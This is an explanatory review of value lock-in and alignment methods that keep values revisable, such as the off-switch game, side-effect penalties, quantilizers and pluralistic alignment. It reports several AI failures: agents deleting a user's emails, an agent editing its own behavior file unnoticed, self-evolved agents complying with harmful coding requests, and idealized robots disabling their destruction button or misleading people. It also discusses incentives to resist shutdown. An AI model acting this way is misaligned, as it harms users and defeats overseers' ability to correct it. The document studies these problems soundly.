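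The institution also needs successors who will act on the stored values. Human officials have their own aims, such as status, but developers could test AI officials in many simulated situations and perhaps inspect their reasoning. The AI officials might still change as they learned, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original for each important decision, or take a vote among copies with different experiences. A vote cancels out random changes, but not a change that the same argument produces in every copy. A very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, though in the extreme case this would mean ending philosophy.

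Finally, the institution must survive disasters and rivals. If it had uncontested economic and military power, it could spread copies of itself across the Earth and later to other planets. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a competitor. On this argument, it could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

This claim is about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to try it. It also assumes that people will learn to give AI systems lasting goals, which they can't yet do reliably. The storage step seems the safest, and the last step is the most demanding because it needs one dominant institution. Values could also become locked in without a plan, once technology stops changing, people stop dying of old age, and no set of values gives its holders a competitive advantage.

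Permanence can be good, since the same methods could protect democracy or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. The danger is that the fixed values could contain a serious mistake.

### Why present values are probably mistaken somewhere

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, observes that every generation has been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and that its descendants found its mistakes obvious. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that, given this record, people today are probably also committing some great wrong without knowing it. He added that there are many different ways to be wrong. If a society held 20 independent moral views, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all were right would be 36 percent. Real moral views are not independent, so the true chance could be higher.

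The historical argument doesn't need modern values to be better than earlier ones. Different generations have confidently held opposite views about slavery and the status of women, and they can't all have been right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people today got their values from the same history they are judging, so they will naturally see a trend toward those values as progress. This weakens the case that values have improved, but someone who doubts that there has been any progress has even less reason to think that the present generation is right.

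Later generations may also be unable to find the remaining mistakes the way earlier ones did. Many groups won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking, as Forethought notes, but chickens can't do any of this. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, even if people were wronging them.

### Does every fixed specification go out of date?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026; first appeared December 2025) argues more broadly that optimizing for any fixed statement of values is not enough to keep AI aligned as it becomes more capable and independent.

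The case rests on three premises. Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single scale can rank every outcome. And AI systems change the world in ways that alter what people mean by words such as "honesty".

For example, developers might train an assistant to get a user's consent before taking important actions. The assistant may later become so good at building trust that users approve things they would once have refused. It still gets explicit approval, but "consent" now has two meanings that nobody needed to separate before.

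Only this last premise is about specifications becoming outdated. If data about choices can't settle what is right, new data can't either. A system that updates continuously still has to choose when liberty and equality conflict. Spizzirri accepts both points. The first two premises are therefore problems for any specification, fixed or not.

The last premise supports the idea that fixed specifications go out of date, but some will do so much faster than others. A rule against releasing a deadly virus would need far less reinterpretation than a rule about consent.

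Spizzirri also concedes that current methods are useful because developers update specifications often enough to keep the mismatch between them and people's values tolerable. Suppose the mismatch grows by one unit a month and becomes dangerous at ten. Updating yearly would then be too slow, but updating every six months would be enough. If more capable AI makes the mismatch grow ten times as fast, developers must update more than once a month. The conclusion therefore depends on how fast the mismatch grows and how fast people can correct it.

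The paper asserts that the most capable systems will learn to exploit the mismatch faster than developers can close it, but it doesn't measure either rate. Its main evidence is a set of experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models misbehaved more when they had tools and could act on their own. These results show that good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another, but they don't establish that outdated values caused the misbehavior.

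Spizzirri replies that faster updates would not be enough, because they put new content into old concepts. But the people who write an update can change the concepts too. Once they notice that "consent" has two meanings, they can put both into the next version. The reply is stronger against automatic retraining on users' ratings, where the two meanings may go unnoticed.

Spizzirri proposes an "open specification" instead, in which a system's values keep developing through its dealings with people and the system can revise its own moral concepts. Spizzirri acknowledges that the system's values might diverge from human ones, that someone might manipulate it, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. Spizzirri argues that people could watch for these problems and step in, as they do when children's moral development goes wrong. The comparison is doubtful,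 because parents are much more powerful than young children and understand them far better than anyone understands a new kind of AI. The paper's case for letting AI systems revise their own specifications is therefore much weaker than its case for revising specifications at all, which is good.

Some gaps in a written specification may also matter less than the paper suggests. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees that nobody can write down a complete measure of value, but argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. This could help a model apply a rule sensibly in cases its writers didn't foresee. But the text records values that people have already expressed, so it helps less with values they have yet to develop.

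### Proposals to wait and reflect

Several proposals would postpone the choice of final aims. In 2004 Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The AI does this reflection on people's behalf, so the result depends on how its designers define the process.

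MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", in which people first make the world safe from catastrophe and then take their time debating what the best society would be. *Viatopia* proposes a more general goal. A viatopia is a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody knows yet what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. The essay compares a society in this state to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. Its provisional list of a viatopia's features includes a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

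These proposals are more attractive if reflection tends to make people's values converge. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on this most directly, because the AI has little to act on if people's considered wishes conflict.

Forethought doubts that reflection would bring people's moral views close enough together. People who disagree about morality now agree on goods such as health because these are useful for almost any purpose. With much more power over the world, they would pursue their final aims more directly, and those aims differ. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for an unchanging state of bliss, which would look empty to someone who values the satisfaction of many different desires.

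The essay compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start together will still be close after ten meters, but small differences in direction will take them far apart over a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws them to the same place. In a simple model, two people each take 10,000 one-meter steps, forward or back at random, and typically end up about 140 meters apart. If they also move 1 percent of the way toward a common point at each step, they stay about 10 meters apart however long they walk. Even weak shared reasons could therefore keep people fairly close.

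People disagree about whether such reasons exist. If there are objective moral truths, Forethought thinks people are more likely to agree on them, but may not want to act on them because they could seem alien. If there are none, reflection leaves many choices open. Two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

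People might also ignore the result. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would favor spending the money differently, and buy the present anyway.

These doubts apply to a very demanding standard. *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have, and assumes that few possible futures would achieve that much. Moral growth requires much less agreement. For example, people could come to agree that factory farming is wrong without agreeing on what the best possible experience is.

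Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But a bargain includes only the values that someone holds at the time. A permanent bargain could lock in several sets of values and still exclude any discovered later.

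### How open values can get worse

Values that remain open can also change for the worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. People can also change their views for reasons unrelated to whether the new view is right. The Mormon Church prohibited polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

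Some ideas may spread because they are catchy. One essay on reflection defines a trap as a set of values that is both "viral" and bad. Values are viral if merely considering them gives a person a more than 50 percent chance of adopting them permanently, and bad if they are at most 1 percent as good as the values the person would reach through perfect reflection. People have to listen to unfamiliar ideas to find better values, but listening exposes them to traps.

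Suppose one unfamiliar set of values in a hundred is good, and one in a hundred is a trap that catches anyone who considers it. Someone who considers them one at a time has a 50 percent chance of finding a good one before falling into a trap. A filter that removed 90 percent of the traps would raise this to 91 percent. If the filter also removed half of the good ones, the chance would still be 83 percent.

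The hard part is building a filter that recognizes a trap before anyone has considered it. One suggestion is to simulate how a person would react to an idea and check whether a sound argument or a psychological weakness persuaded them. Another is to consider only values that allow people to keep considering others, though a subtler trap could pass that test. Whoever controlled the filter could also use it to suppress good ideas.

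There is little evidence that such extreme traps exist. The essay points to the spread of Christianity and Islam, but conquest helped spread both, and many people consider a religion without adopting it. The worry is more plausible for future AI systems that could test millions of messages to find the most persuasive. Even without a true trap, an idea that spreads easily could crowd out a better one for a long time.

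Competition can change a society's values even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group puts everything it can into growth and expands by 3 percent a year, while the other spends more on leisure and care and expands by 2 percent. If the first group starts with 1 percent of the resources, it will have half of them after about 470 years. The second group may never have agreed to a world that rewards growth above everything else.

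Competition might sometimes favor good values. Forethought considers the possibility that people who care about future generations will save more and gradually control more of the world's wealth. But a miser who saved just as patiently would gain wealth in the same way.

### The safety of open-ended AI

AI systems that keep producing new things raise the same conflict on a smaller scale. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes it as a tension between control and creativity. The paper imagines two societies trying to develop a technology, one where scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, and another where a central agency decides what they study and whom they may tell. The free society would probably discover more, but its discoveries might include new biological weapons.

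Part of the difficulty is that a designer of an open-ended system controls the results only indirectly. The designer chooses incentives that might lead to a goal, but the resulting agents may want something different from both the goal and the incentives. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people's ability to go beyond the incentives that shaped them. It might therefore be desirable for AI agents to do the same.

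This is a good reason to doubt that perfect obedience to an early objective is always best. But people who build AI are in the designer's position, and a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a serious failure. Humans are also a single case, and they judge it by their own values. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations. They note that breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, while the cane toads people released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

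Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. By definition, such a system always goes on to produce outputs that are harder to predict than its earlier ones, so passing a safety test now may reveal little about what it will do later, especially if its goals also change.

But the definition also requires learnability, so the argument supports continuous monitoring more than it supports avoiding open-ended systems altogether. Unpredictable outputs can also be harmless, as surprising proofs usually are. Sheth and colleagues accept that the definition alone doesn't imply alignment failures. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse, but they give examples rather than a proof. Proof checkers are an exception in one narrow field, because they allow stranger proofs without increasing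 the risk of accepting a false one.

Existing agents are not fully open-ended, but they provide some evidence of drift. Sheth and colleagues describe reports about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it condensed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly task that added instructions to the file governing its own behavior, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks.

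In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect. They had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 percent of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4 percent with the strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Nobody had attacked the agent or retrained the underlying model. *SEABench* (2026) calls this kind of drift, without an attacker, "endogenous misalignment".

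In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models records of past actions and the feedback they had received. Leading models of the time often chose what had worked before, even when it harmed the user. One medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test shows that such failures can happen but not how often they would arise in ordinary use.

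The agents' behavior changed because of what had earned success or good feedback, and nothing checked whether the change was an improvement, so none of this was moral growth. A system whose values can change may therefore be no better at responding to moral reasons than one whose values are fixed.

### Fixed safeguards and fixed final aims

A society can make some rules hard to change without deciding what the future should be for. A safeguard limits what people or AI systems may do while that question is open, whereas a final aim defines what an optimizer pursues. In the OpenClaw case, a separate program that the agent couldn't edit could have blocked every deletion until the user approved it. This would have protected the emails without anyone specifying in advance which ones mattered.

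A mistaken safeguard can do harm. A ban on a line of medical research, for example, might delay a cure for decades. But a mistaken final aim affects everything the optimizer does, and a more capable optimizer can do more damage with it. This is a reason to be more willing to lock in safeguards than final aims.

Several people who want to leave values open also want some things to be stable. Sheth and colleagues suggest that open-ended systems could have some rules they must never violate. *Viatopia* includes enough stability that no one can easily overturn the institutions that let people reflect.

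The distinction is not always clear, because safeguards also express values. A rule that leaves every major decision to human voters gives animals no vote. An institution could also ban moral philosophy and call the ban a safeguard against dangerous ideas, although the ban would protect the institution's final aims from criticism. It therefore matters whether people can still discover that a safeguard is wrong and change it. A ban on seizing permanent power helps preserve that ability, while a ban on moral debate removes it. But any procedure for changing a safeguard also gives people a way to abolish it when a catchy bad idea persuades them, and it is unclear how difficult the procedure should be.

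## Alignment methods that leave room for revision

A procedure for revising an AI system's values works only if the system lets people use it. A system that maximizes a fixed objective has an incentive to resist, because rewriting the objective or switching the system off will usually lower its score on the original objective. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove or weaken this incentive, but they have tested most of them only on small problems.

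### Uncertainty about the objective

One approach is to leave the system unsure what its objective is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a robot earn the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Both try to maximize the expected total of

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and narrows it by watching what the person does.

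Because the person and the robot earn the same reward, the person can gain by teaching the robot what they value. In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot with no other information would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that they are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

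Such games are hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. They could then solve larger problems, in which the person's best strategy still included teaching.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to shutdown. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The robot's incentive to wait is

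Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for option value, with the person's decision as the new information.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −15. The table shows how the robot's incentive changes as it becomes more confident that the action is good. The last column gives the highest error rate the person can have before the robot does better by acting immediately.

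| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The main objection to the approach is that a robot becomes more certain as it learns, and once it is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also acknowledge that their result depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

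Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In the off-switch game, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

It would do little harm for the robot to stop deferring to people if it had learned the truth. But it can't learn an answer that its range of possibilities leaves out, just as the optimizer couldn't learn that the preserved valley had value after ruling that out. It would have to interpret people's objections as mistakes or as evidence for one of the answers it does consider. The original game also assumes that θ never changes and that the person already knows it, so although the game covers people who can't write down their values, it doesn't cover people who have yet to discover them.

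### Penalties for closing options

Another approach leaves the objective alone but charges the agent for removing possibilities. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state used for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by how much harder it has become to reach other states:

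d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max[R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0].

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls as the trip from x to y gets longer, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach y.

Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements. Pushing a box into a corner puts 40 out of reach forever, while pushing it sideways puts only 5 out of reach. If travel time doesn't matter, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.05, so with a large enough penalty weight β, the agent pushes the box sideways even if that takes longer. A simpler penalty, which checks only whether the agent can return to its starting state, is the same for both moves because neither can be exactly undone. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of this test, the simpler penalty failed and relative reachability succeeded.

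Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. The penalty for taking action a in state s is proportional to

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where Q_i is the most the agent could still earn under the i-th auxiliary function and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues generated these functions at random, so none of them described what people cared about. As few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in a box-pushing test. The reason seems to be that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything.

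The full method passed all five tests on small grids. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing its own good work and blocking a process already under way. A simpler version that didn't plan ahead failed the off-switch test.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to do a different task later. The extra reward is proportional to

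Σ F(i) V_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and V_i(s) measures how quickly the agent could complete it from state s. They gave every possible goal state the same probability. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent without the extra reward caused three side effects per round on average, and one using a neural network to estimate the reward caused about one. Exact calculation prevented side effects completely in the smaller puzzles, but ran out of memory on this one.

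### Compared with what?

All of these penalties depend on the choice of baseline, and each obvious choice leads to bad behavior in some test.

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as the agent found it | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescues a vase from the belt for a reward, then puts it back to break |
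| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Opens a door and leaves it open, so the wind breaks a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the last baseline in their 2018 paper and the middle one in their 2020 paper. In both the vase and door examples, the agent cancels an effect of its own actions. Closing the door is good and putting the vase back is bad only because people want the vase intact. The penalty was supposed to work without anyone having to specify such preferences.

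"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If a car on a winding road would crash by default, a penalty measured against that default won't discourage it from spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

These methods may also discourage discovery. Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent penalized only for losses had no reason to leave its off switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes. Their future-task method doesn't penalize gains, but with a baseline, it gives no reward for tasks that would have been impossible if the agent had done nothing. An agent that developed the first antibiotic would earn no extra reward for the operations that antibiotics made safer.

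### Keeping people able to pursue many goals

The penalties measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can do. A robot that took over a town's only workshop could keep all its own options while the residents lost theirs.

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of control called empowerment, which some researchers have since applied to the people AI agents assist. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, or how much an observer could learn about the outcome from knowing the action. If eight buttons each open a different door, the person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. The person has zero bits if every button opens a door at random.

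Empowerment counts possible outcomes regardless of which ones they are. An agent that removed one outcome and added another could leave the total unchanged, even if people cared much more about the one they lost.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person can achieve. The AI system doesn't try to learn which goals people actually have. In the version that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a set of axioms, a person's power is

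I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g, with a discount for delay. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who has a 50 percent chance of getting any of four outcomes has 0 bits.

The measure allows for human error, so more options don't always mean more power. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any other single option. Power is 1.8 bits with 5 options, peaks at 2.4 bits with 19, and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because the person so often picks the wrong one. The robot may also ask people to confirm their orders. If they make mistakes 10 percent of the time and a delay of one step lowers a goal's value by 1 percent, one confirmation raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly.

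But people can have options they don't want. The measure gives all goals equal weight, so a choice among 19 toothpastes counts as much as a choice among 19 careers. Legalizing kidney sales could leave someone in debt worse off, because creditors could then demand that they sell one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by what it learns about people, but this would bring back some of the risk of learning the wrong values.

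To discourage unequal power, they combine individuals' power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit. If ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last bit, but large enough gains to two others can. To rule out such a trade however many of the world's roughly eight billion people gained, ξ would have to be about 33. The formula can therefore limit inequality, but someone has to choose how much.

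The more the system expects an action to increase long-term human power, the more likely it is to take that action. Heitzig and Potham prove several results about small, idealized situations. In one, a robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. They also expect that the system might mislead people about one another's behavior if false beliefs helped people coordinate.

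Both results are serious problems for moral growth. A society might decide, for good reasons, to live without the system, and the system would prevent it from doing so. Still, the measure has an advantage over a list of present values because it counts any goal that the system's model of the world can represent, even one that nobody has yet. The system therefore has less reason to keep people's values as they are.

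### Optimizing less

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues its objective. For example, a satisficer (economist Herbert Simon's term) accepts any option that is good enough. This doesn't rule out extreme plans. If the goal is to make at least 100 paperclips, a plan to turn a whole city into paperclips also meets it.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 to make extreme plans unlikely. It works as follows:

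1. Start with a distribution P over actions that people trust, such as the actions of careful employees.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together have probability q under P.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under P.

With the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), no action x can have a probability above P(x)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

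E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ P(x) c(x)/q = E_P[c]/q,

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is. If one in a million of the trusted actions is disastrous and q is 1 percent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Someone who searched hard for the apple that scored highest on a faulty test might be much more likely to end up with the rotten one.

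A quantilizer also preserves variety. If P gives 10,000 stories equal probability and q is 1 percent, it picks evenly among the best 100, while a maximizer always picks the same one. Changes to the training objective can also restore variety, though most of them don't guarantee a bound on harm.

The same limit applies to discoveries. If a brilliant idea has a one in a billion chance under P, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent can raise that to at most one in ten million. A KL penalty has no such ceiling, so a high enough reward can raise the chance further. Lowering q makes a rare idea more likely but weakens the protection by the same factor.

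The guarantee also depends on the quality of the starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Records of human behavior include mistakes, and a model trained to imitate people may do things no careful person would. Small risks also add up. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a system that makes 1,000 independent decisions has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one.

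*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) expects that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, and cites experiments in which this prevented agents from cheating over several steps.

### Representing many people's values

The methods so far do little to settle whose values a system should serve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

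Suppose 70 percent of a population thinks that eating meat is acceptable and 30 percent thinks it is wrong. An Overton pluralistic model would present both positions in every reply. A steerable one would answer from a vegetarian's perspective if the user asked it to. A distributional one would defend meat-eating in about 70 percent of its replies and oppose it in the rest, so a user who asked once would see only one side.

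Later work has produced more methods and tests, but simple approaches remain competitive. Modular Pluralism combines a main model with other models that represent particular communities. *VITAL* (2025) reports that ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values on health questions than Modular Pluralism did. The method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives without a separate model to combine them.

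Measuring success is difficult. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models' decisions with those of different organizations. In one area, models were about equally accurate even though their decision processes matched an organization's policy to very different degrees, so checking only their answers would have hidden the difference. Some tests use simulated people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset of synthetic profiles and feedback for 1,500 users. Such data is cheap, but it can't be relied on to include views that its designers don't know about and their models haven't learned.

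Pluralistic alignment protects disagreement that already exists. This matters for moral growth because many accepted views began as minority ones. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, a difficulty that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. In many places in 1700, most educated people would have left the abolition of slavery off a list of reasonable answers. A distributional model of the same population would have produced that answer so rarely that most users would never have seen it.

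### Learning from moral change

Most alignment methods aim at people's values at one time, which risks locking those values in. *ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024) instead proposes training AI systems to follow the way values change. It uses nine centuries of text to build 18 language models that represent different periods, and sets three tasks for alignment methods: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next change, and handling a feedback loop in which the AI and people influence each other. Qiu and colleagues address the same risk in their later work on the Lock-in Hypothesis.

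The paper offers two simple kinds of algorithm as starting points. A lifelong algorithm keeps updating to match current values, and an extrapolative one predicts how those values will change. If support for a reform were 20, 30 and 40 percent in three successive generations, the lifelong algorithm would aim for 40 percent and the extrapolative one, with a straight-line forecast, for 50.

Values can also change for the worse, and neither algorithm distinguishes improvement from decline. If support for persecuting a minority had risen from 20 to 40 percent, the extrapolative algorithm would predict a further rise, and it would score well if the prediction came true. The surviving text also comes mostly from people who could write and whose work others chose to preserve. A moral question that nobody has raised yet has no trend to extrapolate.

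Even so, the tasks reveal that a model can match today's views perfectly and still be slow to adapt when those views change. Tests based on present opinion can't detect this weakness.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's Claude models are a useful deployed example of these ideas because Anthropic trains them with a written constitution. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes the first version, from 2023, as a set of rules. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reports that the company moved away from a simple list in January 2026. The new text explains Anthropic's reasons and relies more on Claude's judgment.

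On pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. It also asks Claude to help people on their own terms, to be wary of making the world less diverse, and to treat ethics as an open subject of inquiry instead of adopting a fixed theory. These instructions describe an attitude and don't specify how varied Claude's answers should be, so a model could follow them in every conversation and still give millions of people the same tactful advice.

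Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to help with it, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent people from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Claude is supposed to keep this priority even when it is confident in its own judgment. This answers the objection that an AI will stop deferring once it is certain, but only if training produces that priority.

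The constitution also covers its own revision. Anthropic expects parts of it to look misguided later, perhaps even deeply wrong, and plans to change it. The company asks Claude models for feedback on the text, and it has made large changes before, when it replaced the 2023 rules. However, Anthropic decides which changes to make, so it has more power to revise the values than the people they affect do.

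A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some acquaintances think it is safer to train models simply to obey instructions, an approach they attribute to OpenAI. They worry that a model with long-term goals might decide to evade human control for the greater good, even if it also has firm prohibitions. The worry is reasonable, since such goals give a model a reason to resist correction. But an obedient model provides no protection when the people instructing it have bad aims, including making their own values permanent.

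### Variety, discovery and moral growth compared

The methods address different parts of the worry about optimization.

| Method | Uniformity | Discovery | Moral growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | Little direct effect | Can uncover preferences people already have | Allows correction while the uncertainty lasts |
| Option-preserving penalties | Protect some existing variety | Keep later searches possible, but can discourage new abilities | Keep some choices reversible |
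| Human power | Rewards a range of choices | Rewards new abilities that the model can represent | Doesn't favor present goals, but may keep the system in place |
| Quantilizers | Preserve variety among good answers | Limit how far rare ideas can rise | Little direct effect |
| Pluralistic alignment | Preserves existing views | Little direct effect | Keeps minority views available |
| *ProgressGym* | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Aims at it, but can mistake change for progress |

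None of these methods is a way of searching for new things. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty. A robot could keep every room in a building accessible without entering any of them, and a model could represent every current opinion on animal welfare without suggesting a new argument.

Designers would therefore have to combine these methods with something that explores, such as novelty search or an archive of varied solutions. This is easiest when the exploration happens in a simulation or a proof checker, where failures do no damage. It is harder when people can learn only by trying something in the real world, such as a new kind of school, because a strong penalty for irreversible effects could prevent the experiment.
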